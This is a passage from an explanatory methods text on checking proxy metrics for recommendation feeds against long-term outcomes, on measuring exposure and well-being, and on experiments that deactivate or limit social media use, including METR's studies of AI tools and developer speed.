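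A short experiment can check the second condition, but checking the third again requires measuring the outcome. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a surrogate may fail one and still correctly predict the direction of the effect on the outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) adds that confirming them in one study protects against the paradox in the next only if the relation between surrogate and outcome stays exactly the same, which is unlikely.

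*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out a more practical check, three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed in 2013. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a path that avoids the surrogate? Might a common cause explain the link between surrogate and outcome? Might the treatment move the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is fairly safe. The answers are judgements, and "probably not" is hard to defend for a feed tuned to viewing time, which could fail each test in quite ordinary ways. The feed could make people lose sleep, free evenings could explain both longer viewing and better outcomes, and the extra viewing could come from people the feed annoys.

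### The surrogate index

Several early measures together may carry more of an effect than any one of them. Smaller classes could raise pupils' later earnings by improving their maths, language and social skills, and a maths test would register only part of that. Athey and colleagues combine early measures into a *surrogate index*, which is the long-term outcome as predicted from all of them. The method needs a short experiment that lacks the long-term outcome, and historical records that include it but need not say who was treated. It has three steps:

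1. In the historical records, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the early measures S and people's background characteristics X. The prediction is μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Use the model to predict a long-term outcome for each person in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

If the model is linear, the predicted long-term effect is the sum of the effects on the early measures, each multiplied by its coefficient. Suppose viewers' satisfaction after a year is 0.2 points higher for each extra day a week they open the feed, and 0.5 points higher for each extra star in their ratings. A new ranking adds half a day a week of use and lowers ratings by 0.3 stars. The predicted effect is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = −0.05 points, so the ranking looks slightly harmful even though visits have risen.

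Besides random or near-random assignment, the method relies on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the early measures, taken together, meet Prentice's criterion, given people's background. *Comparability* means that the early measures relate to the outcome in the same way in the historical records as in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a paper on long-term effects in online experiments, treats surrogacy as constancy across treated and control groups, and comparability as constancy across short and long experiments.

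Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. In records of informative adverts, people who click are more likely to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales. If a clickbait advert then gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, an index based on those records predicts sales that don't happen. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error, because people tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

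They also tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where they had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and tried to estimate them from Riverside's early results and the records of three other sites. The programme had raised average employment in Riverside by 6.4 percentage points. The index gave an estimate of 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 6.1 with six quarters. Projecting the average effect of the first six quarters forward gave 11.7, which was too high because the benefit faded.

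This match is impressive, but it depended heavily on the assumptions. Comparability failed a statistical test. With six quarters of data, among people with the same early records, long-term employment was still about a point lower in Riverside than at the other sites. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The researchers could tell that surrogacy was roughly right only because they had the long-term results. The early measures also included employment itself, which is much more closely related to later employment than minutes watched are to later well-being.

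### Comparing effects across past experiments

Large technology companies have thousands of past experiments to draw on, which most medical researchers lack. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) presents the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. Each past experiment that measured both proxy and outcome gives one point on a graph, with the effect on the proxy along one axis and the effect on the outcome along the other. If the changes that raised the proxy most also raised the outcome most, that is evidence for the proxy. Random assignment prevents differences in viewers' free evenings from creating this pattern by themselves, as they can in ordinary records. The workshop's participants preferred the method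 for that reason, though few companies have enough long experiments to rely on it alone.

The "outcome" in this work is usually commercial, such as whether subscribers stay or how many people use the service each day six months later. If the outcome of interest is viewers' well-being, the companies are checking one proxy against another. The same method could use satisfaction or sleep instead, but the companies would have to measure those in many experiments.

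*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from the first 14 days of Netflix experiments with the effects measured at day 63. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, which is a fairly good result, but agreement can be easy to reach if many experiments show no clear effect on either date. The 14-day predictions identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results.

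The graph of past experiments can mislead. Most product changes have tiny effects, so much of what an experiment measures is chance. If a few more keen viewers happen to land in the treatment group, that group will watch more and cancel fewer subscriptions. Both measures will seem to improve even if the change did nothing, and over many experiments these chance differences produce a convincing upward slope.

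Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, simulated 1,500 experiments in which the true effects on proxy and outcome had a correlation of only 0.2. The noise in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The correlation an analyst should expect to see is then

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53,

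which makes a poor proxy look respectable. The example is exaggerated, but in their real data many proxies had noise correlations of about 0.6. Sigerson and colleagues describe a simple way to expose the problem. Shuffle the records of who received which version, so that no true effects remain, and draw the graph again. The slope is still there.

More experiments do not cure this. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), a group working with Netflix data, show that the expected covariance between measured effects is approximately

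Λ + 4Ω/n,

where Λ is the covariance between the true effects, Ω is the covariance between the two measures across individual people, and n is the number of people in each experiment. The number of experiments does not appear. Ten thousand small tests would estimate the wrong number very precisely.

Larger experiments help because they shrink the second term. Analysts can also estimate that term and subtract it, or they can randomly split each experiment's participants into two halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. A chance surplus of keen viewers in one half does not affect the results in the other, so only the real effects of the change can produce a slope.

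A correct slope may leave out harm that does not pass through the proxy. Bibaut and colleagues show that if changes also affect the outcome directly, the slope can still recover the part of the effect that passes through the proxy, provided the direct effects are unrelated to the effects on the proxy. A company could then accurately predict the benefit of extra viewing but miss the lost sleep entirely. If the changes that raise viewing most also disturb sleep most, the slope itself will be wrong.

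Tripuraneni and colleagues score a proxy by how well its *measured* effect tracks the *true* effect on the outcome:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects).

Suppose that star ratings have a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome but eight times as much noise as signal, while minutes watched have a correlation of 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as signal. Ratings score 0.27 and minutes score 0.45, so minutes are the better guide. In an experiment a hundred times larger, ratings score 0.77 and minutes score 0.50, so ratings are better. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) extends this to experiments that also measure the outcome itself. Its decision rule gives the outcome more weight as the experiment grows, and gives the proxy no weight in an infinitely large one.

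Across 307 experiments on a real recommendation system, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the best combination of proxies had a quality of 0.30, and the best single proxy 0.26. On their model's assumptions, a quality of 0.30 means that the measured proxy effect and the true long-term effect have the same sign about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The signs are more likely to match when the measured effect is large. A small advantage over chance is valuable to a company that makes thousands of decisions, but the proxy is weak evidence about any one change.

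### When a validated proxy becomes the target

The experts at the workshop thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run, or the reverse. Microsoft had reported finding no experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But systematic public evidence is scarce, and the known exceptions are often changes to the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those that held back clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it. A feed tuned to engagement constantly faces this trade-off between engagement and quality, so its operator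 has less reason to be reassured that such reversals are rare in general.

Choosing a proxy as the target also changes which experiments people run, an example of Goodhart's law. One workshop participant described a team that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the original correlation existed because people who liked the service came back, and the notification doesn't make them like it.

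Past validation of a proxy can mislead when the mix of changes shifts. Suppose that better recommendations and reminders each raise a proxy by 1 point, but better recommendations raise the outcome by 2 points and reminders lower it by 0.5. If 90% of past changes were better recommendations, the outcome rose by an average of 1.75 for each point of proxy. Reminders are easier to build, so once the company rewards teams for the proxy, 80% of new changes are reminders. The average gain is now 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. The proxy rises as fast as before, and a prediction based on the past data would still be 1.75. Proxy decoupling can therefore occur even when each kind of change has the same effect as before.

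Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes past and future experiments come from the same population, and that it may fail where conditions are changing quickly. The workshop participants generally agreed that surrogates work well only within one class of experiment, so a formula learned from notification experiments could be badly wrong about ranking. Long experiments are also unrepresentative, because teams tend to end tests early when the effects are very large. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix tried to limit the problem when it adopted a new proxy by checking it against 123 past tests chosen for their similarity to the future tests it would guide. But similarity has to be judged in advance, and teams may change what they build after the proxy is in use.

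The remedy is to validate the proxy again with experiments that began after it became the target. The company could pick a random sample of new tests, keep them running until it can measure the outcome, and compare the results with the proxy's predictions. The sample needs to be random because teams would otherwise continue the tests they already liked. In the example, the forecast is 1.75 and the true average is 0. If each test measures the outcome with a standard error of 2 points, a single test could not reveal this gap, but the average of 25 tests, with a standard error of 0.4 points, would show it clearly.

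A proxy can work on average and still fail for one group, such as teenagers in a feed used mostly by adults. *PROXIMA* (2026) presents a method that scores how reliable an existing proxy is and looks for segments of users where it fails. When results differ from forecasts, mediation analysis can help explain why by separating the effect that passes through the proxy from the effect that does not.

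## How exposure and human outcomes are measured

Checking a proxy in this way requires measuring the outcome and recording people's *exposure*, meaning how long they used a system and what it showed them. Drug researchers know the dose because they supply the pills, but researchers studying a feed from outside the company don't know people's exposure at the start, because every viewer gets a different feed and only the company has the full logs.

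### Records of use

The simplest instrument is the phone's own screen-time log, which records how many minutes each app is on screen. Participants can send researchers a screenshot of the log every week. It is more reliable than memory, but it leaves out time on other devices and doesn't show what participants saw in each app. *Passive metering* uses an app that participants install to record which program is open at each moment, so researchers can also identify late-night use. Some metering apps also take frequent screenshots, which show the content but also capture private messages.

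In *data donation*, participants download their own history from a platform and give it to researchers. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data. A donated history can go back years before the study began, but it usually lists what someone watched rather than everything the feed offered. People with something to hide may also decline to donate.

The most detailed outside record of exposure comes from a *browser extension*, a small program added to a web browser that can read and change the pages a person visits. Because researchers can use an extension to change the feed as well as record it, it is the main tool for reranking experiments run without a platform's help.

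### How an extension changes a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to build such an extension. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, they compared five alternative rankings with the platforms' own among 9,386 people. Their system worked in five steps:

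1. When a participant opens the feed, the extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends, before the browser displays them.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server, where software scores each post, for example for insults or compassion.
3. The server reorders the posts, removes some or adds new ones. Adverts and posts without text stay where they were.
4. The browser displays the new list in the platform's usual design.
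5. The extension logs which posts appear on the screen and what the participant likes or shares. Once a minute it also records whether the platform is the page in use.

The control group's posts also went to the server and came back unchanged. The server waited half a second before replying in every group, because a slower feed might itself put people off, and the researchers would then have mistaken that for an effect of the ranking. The total delay was one to two seconds. In an earlier experiment that Piccardi and colleagues ran on X with 1,256 people, the feed took about three seconds longer to load at the start of a visit, and only 24 people mentioned noticing the delay.

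Logs are necessary even when researchers control the feed, because two treatments that sound like opposites may differ greatly in strength. The X experiment showed one group less hostile political content and another group more. According to *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), the extension moved roughly ten times as many posts down per person in the first group as it moved up in the second. Logs can also fail. A software fault corrupted the record of Facebook posts viewed before September 2024, so Stray and colleagues could not calculate engagement per post viewed, which they had planned to do.

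### Blind spots and costs

The worst gap is phone use, because extensions of this kind run in desktop browsers and most people use social media mainly through mobile apps. Piccardi and colleagues explain that security features in those apps stop outsiders from intercepting the traffic, and that app stores do not allow modified versions. Stray and colleagues therefore recruited people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer.

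If a browser extension changes the ranking of a feed on people's computers but not on their phones, their phone use dilutes the measured effect. Suppose a ranking would raise satisfaction by 0.1 standard deviations (SD) if it applied everywhere, but the extension reaches only 30% of a person's viewing. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the measured effect would be 0.03 SD. The number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so the study would need about eleven times as many people as it would to detect the full 0.1 SD.

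An extension can also rearrange only the posts the platform sends. If the platform chose those posts for engagement, any reordering will still be a list of engaging posts, unless the researchers collect others to insert. The platform also keeps learning from participants' behaviour. People who see fewer angry posts click on fewer of them, and the platform may then send fewer, so the measured effect would combine the researchers' treatment with the platform's reaction. Finally, because the extension changes the feed only for scattered individuals, the experiment would miss any adversarial response from uploaders.

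Recruitment is expensive. Stray's team had budgeted $20 for each installation, but advertising on social media cost $50 to $90, so the team turned to market research firms. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that of every 1,000 people who started the screening survey, roughly 300 qualified and were interested, 60 installed the extension, and 30 completed the first survey and kept the extension. The update put the cost at $60 to $65 per participant, including payments to participants. The final paper reports a larger sample and recruitment costs of over $400,000, which is at least $43 for each of the 9,386 participants, or $107 for each of the 3,739 who answered the last survey. The software cost another $400,000. The team thought that a later study could halve the cost per participant by reusing the software and the panel.

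A cheaper option is to use an open network. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes platforms on which researchers can modify the feed, the notifications and the app itself. This would remove the phone problem, but a finding from an open network may not apply to a feed that a large company has tuned for years.

### Access to platforms' own data

Platforms hold the most complete exposure records, and some used to share part of them. Twitter (now X) withdrew free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

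Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right, at least on paper, to access data from platforms and search engines that reach about 45 million people in the EU, or 10% of the population. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that researchers apply to the company for publicly accessible data and to a national regulator for internal data. Before researchers can access internal data, the regulator must approve them as "vetted researchers". To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also study "systemic risk" in the EU, request no more data than they need, and publish the results free of charge.

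The second route opened on 28 October 2025. Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 without obtaining any data. In mid-September, Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) summarised a conference talk in which Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS said that regulators had still approved no requests. One team applied on the first day and was refused on 19 February 2026. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of seven criteria, including proof that the applicants qualified as researchers.

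Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that in August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of services the law covers. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, which would let outsiders compare effects on proxies and outcomes across many tests. But Article 40 gives access only to data that a company holds, so a successful request will not show how a feed affects users' sleep if the company has never measured their sleep.

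### Surveys, tests and prices

Researchers usually have to collect outcome data themselves. The standard tool is a *validated scale*, a fixed set of questions whose scores earlier researchers have checked against other evidence, such as clinicians' diagnoses. Stray and colleagues used the WHO-5, on which people report how often they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their days interesting. Depression scales cover symptoms such as hopelessness and loss of interest. Using these scales makes studies comparable, but people typically have to sum up a week or two from memory.

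*Momentary surveys* avoid that by asking people several times a day how they feel now. An extension can put such a question inside the feed, where it can refer to a particular post. *Social-Annotate* (2026) presents a tool that does this on six services, including Instagram, WhatsApp and X. Stray and colleagues inserted one question a week, and sometimes asked whether reading the platform that day made people feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". They found no significant effects on these answers, possibly because few people responded. Placement also affects the answers, because people have just read the posts above the question. Only people who open the feed can answer, so if harder tuning drives away the unhappiest viewers, the average answer improves even though nobody feels better.

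Some outcomes can be tested directly. In the same experiment, participants judged whether each of five news headlines was true. The researchers had altered two of them. A tutoring program could similarly be tested with an exam that pupils sit without the program. Participants can't raise such a score by working out what the researchers hope to find, but a test covers only one ability.

Economists often measure how much people value a system by the payment they demand to give it up. In a common procedure, a viewer names the lowest sum she would accept to go without a feed for a month, and a computer then draws a random offer. If the offer is at least her price, she receives that amount and has to quit for the month. If it is lower, she keeps the feed and gets nothing. She does best by naming her true price. Suppose the month is worth $50 to her. If she says $80 and the offer is $60, she misses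 a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she says $20 and the offer is $30, she has to give up something worth $50 for $30.

### How errors arise

Demand effects are easier to limit in an extension study than in a withdrawal experiment. Both groups install the same extension and researchers tell neither which ranking it has, so participants have fewer clues about the expected result. Researchers can also estimate demand effects by telling a random half of the participants what the expected result is. If this changes answers by 0.02 SD, demand effects are unlikely to explain an effect of 0.1 SD.

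*Attrition*, the loss of participants during a study, can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a new ranking doesn't change anyone's score, and the group that gets it and the control group each contain 50 people who score 4 and 50 who score 8. If the ranking annoys low scorers and 20 of them leave, that group's average rises from 6 to 6.5. If 20 high scorers leave the control group, its average falls to 5.5. The ranking then appears to raise scores by a full point, even though both groups lost the same number of people.

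In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 17,095 people installed the extension and 3,739 answered the final survey. The sample excludes people who did not keep the extension for a week, but the new rankings cannot have caused those early losses, because reranking started no earlier than two weeks after sign-up. Later losses could have biased the comparison. The researchers found no sign that the treatment and control groups answered the surveys at different rates, which is reassuring but, as the invented example shows, not conclusive.

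Self-reported screen time measures exposure with error. If the errors are random and vary as much between people as true use does, the slope from a regression of mood on reported use will be only half its true size. Errors related to mood are worse, because people who feel low may overestimate their screen time, and heavy reported use will then go with low mood even if actual use does not. In a withdrawal experiment, people asked to cut down may also report less use than their phones would show.

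Scales can be too coarse for the effects under study. The WHO-5 has a standard score from 0 to 100, and moving up one answer on one question adds 4 points. If scores have an SD of 20 points, an effect of 0.03 SD is 0.6 points, which is what would happen if about one person in seven moved up one answer on a single question. People who already give the top answer cannot move up at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

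n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.03² ≈ 17,400

people in each group. An effect of 0.1 SD needs about 1,570. Surveying people before the experiment as well can roughly halve these numbers if the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.7. Even so, when a study of a few thousand people finds "no effect" on well-being, a small effect is still possible, and it could matter for a feed with a billion viewers.

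### Developers who felt faster

A 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the self-reported and measured effects of AI tools on working speed. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Dubach recounts on a personal website that the developers nevertheless thought AI had made them 20% faster. A survey alone would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong. One possible explanation is that the tools made the work less tiring, and the developers took this to mean they were working faster.

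The tools have improved greatly since then, and METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February. For ten developers from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

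METR considers these figures unreliable, this time for reasons other than self-report. Some developers would not join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour (the first study had paid $150). Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Because AI would probably have helped most with the missing people and tasks, METR thinks the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimate.

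The first study may have had a milder version of the same problem. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Random assignment makes a fair comparison only among the tasks that people submit. Withdrawal experiments have a similar weakness, because the people who value a feed most are the least likely to volunteer to give it up.

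METR has since returned to questionnaires as a cheap complement to experiments. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), respondents estimated that their speed had increased about threefold, but the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. METR warns that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The gap between the two estimates suggests that speed is an imperfect proxy for value.

### Which outcome should count

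Accurate instruments can still disagree because they measure different things. In this invented example, researchers compare a feed tuned mildly for watch time with the same feed tuned hard:

| Measure | Mild tuning | Hard tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mood while watching (out of 10) | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Satisfaction with life (out of 10) | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Viewers who would choose the same evening again | 60% | 40% |
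| Payment demanded to quit for a month | $30 | $40 |

The hard-tuned feed does better on mood and payment but worse on sleep and regret. All four results could be correct, since people may find the feed more entertaining and harder to give up, yet sleep less and regret the evening.

Measuring momentary mood doesn't rely on people's memory or on a theory of the good life. But it counts unpleasant content as harmful even when that content is worthwhile, such as news of a war or a friend's illness. Life satisfaction covers more, including the social conditions that Docherty and Biega emphasise, so a change in the feed's ranking may barely affect it. An unchanged score could mean that the feed is harmless or that the question is too broad to detect the harm.

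Considered preference lets people weigh the pleasant against the worthwhile, though they may endorse a more high-minded evening than they would enjoy. Offering them money to give up a feed discourages careless answers, because they must forgo either the feed or the money. But the amount they accept also depends on circumstances that have little to do with benefit. A student short of money may accept $20 to give up a feed that a richer friend would not give up for $100. Someone with a strong habit may demand a high price for a feed that does her no good. She may also need $50 to quit alone, because her friends would still be on it, but be glad if they all quit together.

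The same disagreement occurs in real experiments, where whether a change is an improvement can depend on the outcome considered. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the altered feeds slightly reduced hostility between party supporters, worsened users' reported experiences on the platforms, and had no detectable effect on WHO-5 well-being scores.

Measuring many outcomes makes false positives more likely. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the experiment's registration, lists ten primary outcomes. If a treatment affected none of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Combining questions into an index reduces the number of tests but can hide changes in opposite directions. The index of platform experiences includes both learning something useful and seeing something upsetting, and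 a feed with more news could easily increase both. Budak (2026), one of the researchers, says in the lecture *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that constructing outcomes is one of the difficulties of such work.

When a study tests an operator's claim, its primary measure should be the outcome the operator claims to serve. Other outcomes are still worth reporting, because improving one may worsen another.

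### When a well-being survey becomes the target

An operator might tune its feed to a well-being survey instead of minutes watched. The survey then becomes a proxy, as YouTube's star ratings did. Researchers validated the WHO-5 on people whose answers no feed was tuned to raise, and the score may mean something different once a feed is tuned to raise it. A feed could improve its score by showing a funny clip just before the question, hiding sad news that people would want to know, or retaining cheerful viewers, who would then supply more of the answers. Engineers who try many rankings and keep those with the best answers will tend to keep such shortcuts, even if nobody planned them.

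Chance also makes the chosen ranking look better than it is. Suppose engineers test 20 rankings, none of which affects well-being, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.02 SD. The best of the 20 will appear to raise well-being by about 0.037 SD on average. Repeating the survey with new participants would reveal that error, but not the effect of the funny clip before the question, which would raise the new participants' answers too. Sleep records or an interview some months later could reveal such shortcuts, provided the engineers had not also tuned the rankings to improve those measures.

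## Experiments that take the system away, and attempts to replicate them

A researcher who cannot get data or cooperation from a platform can still pay people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online, and more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the experiment they still used Facebook much less, and they put a lower price on it.

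The gain in well-being seems to conflict with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which users correctly predict how a visit will turn out and so gain nothing on average by quitting. Real users may mispredict their visits, which would also explain why a month away lowered the payment they wanted for staying off Facebook. But people also use Facebook for things that a well-being survey leaves out, such as news, and could sensibly accept a slightly worse mood in exchange.

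### Six weeks away compared with one

Before the 2020 presidential election, academics and Meta employees ran a similar experiment with about twenty times as many people. Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds and asked those who clicked how much money they would want in return for leaving the platform. The main analysis covers adults who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. There were 19,857 of them on Facebook and 15,585 on Instagram, in two parallel experiments.

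The researchers randomly assigned 27% of them to a treatment group, which would get $150 for staying away for six weeks, and the other 73% to a control group, which would get $25 for staying away for one week. Meta deactivated everybody's accounts on 23 September, then restored the control group's a week later and the treatment group's on 4 November, the day after the election. Before and after, participants said how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers averaged the three answers into an index.

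The control group was also paid to leave, so that the two groups would differ only in how long they were away. If the control group had simply carried on, only the treatment group would have thought of itself as part of a study about quitting, and that might have affected its answers. People who hated being cut off might also have dropped out of one group and not the other. However, the design measures the effect of five extra weeks, so it misses any lasting benefit of the first week. It also doesn't remove demand effects entirely, because people know when they have been away for six weeks.

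During those five weeks about 90% of the control group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15–20% of the treatment group. The published effects are for people who actually stayed away, so the researchers had to adjust for incomplete compliance. They scored each person's compliance as

D = 1 − (share of days the person used the platform) / (control group's average share).

D is the proportion by which a person's use fell below the control group's average. Someone who opened Facebook on 18% of days, when the control group averaged 90%, has a D of 0.8. The average difference in D between the groups was 0.871 for Facebook and 0.893 for Instagram. Dividing each platform's intention-to-treat effect by its difference in D gives the effect of staying away completely.

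| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the mood index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Implied intention-to-treat effect | 0.052 SD | 0.037 SD |
| p-value on its own | below 0.001 | 0.016 |
| q-value, allowing for other outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |
| Time on the deactivated app | 37 minutes a day less | 20 minutes a day less |
| Time on all phone apps | 9 minutes a day less | no clear change |

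The division is valid only if the offer affected mood solely by keeping people off the platform. But the treatment group stood to receive $125 more than the control group, and the money alone could cheer people up.

The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment had 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political. Even if deactivation had affected none of them, about three would have passed the usual 5% test by chance. The q-value adjusts for this, and Instagram's is 0.139, above the 0.05 threshold the researchers set in advance. Allcott and colleagues also report the unadjusted p-value of 0.016, which a reader interested only in mood from the start could reasonably use. The evidence for Facebook is stronger by either measure.

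Both effects are small. Averaged over the two platforms and three questions, the change is equivalent to 3.8% of people moving up one answer, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by about 0.27 SD on average, so leaving Facebook had 22% of that effect and leaving Instagram 15%. But the control group's mood was 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than at other times, and staying away removed more than half of that drop.

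Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, about three quarters of the time saved on Facebook went to other apps, as did apparently all of the time saved on Instagram. The Instagram experiment in effect compared Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat, web browsing and other apps, so it is weak evidence about how screen time compares with time offline.

Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 SD), while the Facebook gain came mainly from people aged 35 and over. The researchers had not planned these breakdowns. The differences among the four age and sex groups on Instagram were not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.062), so the figure for young women is weak evidence on its own, though it is a good reason to run another experiment. Heavier users did not clearly gain more than lighter ones on either platform, although they should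 have if each extra minute did the same damage.

Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited ended up in the analysis, and anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to stop using the platform could not take part. Dropout was modest, but the treatment group was about two percentage points more likely than the control group to finish the final survey. Under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, the gain in the index stays above zero for Facebook but not for Instagram.

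### Time limits and a failed replication

Other researchers have asked people to cut down instead of leaving. Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *No More FOMO*, assigned 143 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to carry on as usual or to spend at most 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. After three weeks the limited group was less lonely than the control group, and its members who had started with many depressive symptoms had fewer. Most other measures showed no difference. Young, a co-author, notes that both groups became less anxious and less afraid of missing out, possibly because they were monitoring their own use. Without a control group, those improvements would have looked like effects of the limit.

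Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports that follow-up experiments in 2021 and 2023 again found lower depression among the most depressed students. The 2023 experiment capped use at one hour. Bradley, Howard and colleagues (2026) at Carleton University tried to replicate the original experiment in *Is limiting social media use feasible for young adults?* They ran four preregistered studies with more than 870 people, and well-being did not improve more in the groups with limits than in the control group in any of the four.

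The first three studies took place in late 2022 and had 644 participants under 30. The basic instruction was to use one's top three social apps for no more than 30 minutes a day. One group also had to interact only with people they knew offline, and another applied the limit to the apps they thought affected them most. A further group had a three-hour cap, loose enough to change little, to test whether monitoring screen time alone helps. In an eight-day experiment, Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024) told one group to restrict its water use, to test whether any virtuous-sounding restriction makes people feel better.

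Participants in the Carleton studies sent in weekly screenshots of their phones' screen-time logs. Of the 346 people in the time-limit groups who provided later data, only 10% stayed under the 30-minute limit in even one week, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being*. Fewer than 5% did so for two weeks. For the fourth study, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those assigned to cut back missed the target on all 21 days, and two people met it every day.

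A limit of 30 minutes a day required a much larger cut in 2022 than in the original study. Students in the 2018 and 2021 experiments averaged about an hour a day on social media, so they had to halve their use. The new participants averaged nearly three hours and had to cut their use by about five sixths. Dolan puts the actual cut in the first three studies at 12 to 29 minutes, roughly 8% to 19% of what participants were asked to cut.

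The four studies are therefore good evidence about the effect of advice. A doctor or university that tells young adults to use their phones less, and does nothing else, should not expect them to feel better. It is still unknown what would happen if people really did use their phones less. Those who cut back reported no greater improvement than those who carried on as usual, but that comparison is no longer randomised, because the roughly 35 people who kept to the limit for a week may have differed from the rest in self-control or in how much they used social media to begin with.

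People who start out unhappy may have more to gain from cutting back on social media, because healthy volunteers are often not lonely enough to show an improvement. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes a trial in which a one-hour cap reduced loneliness among young people with symptoms of anxiety and depression. But in the 2020 election study, people with worse mood at the start did not clearly gain more from leaving.

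### How large a study has to be

Most of these experiments were too small to detect an effect like the one for Facebook. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD requires about 17,400 people per group, and an effect of 0.06 SD requires about 4,400. The original time-limit study had about 70 per group.

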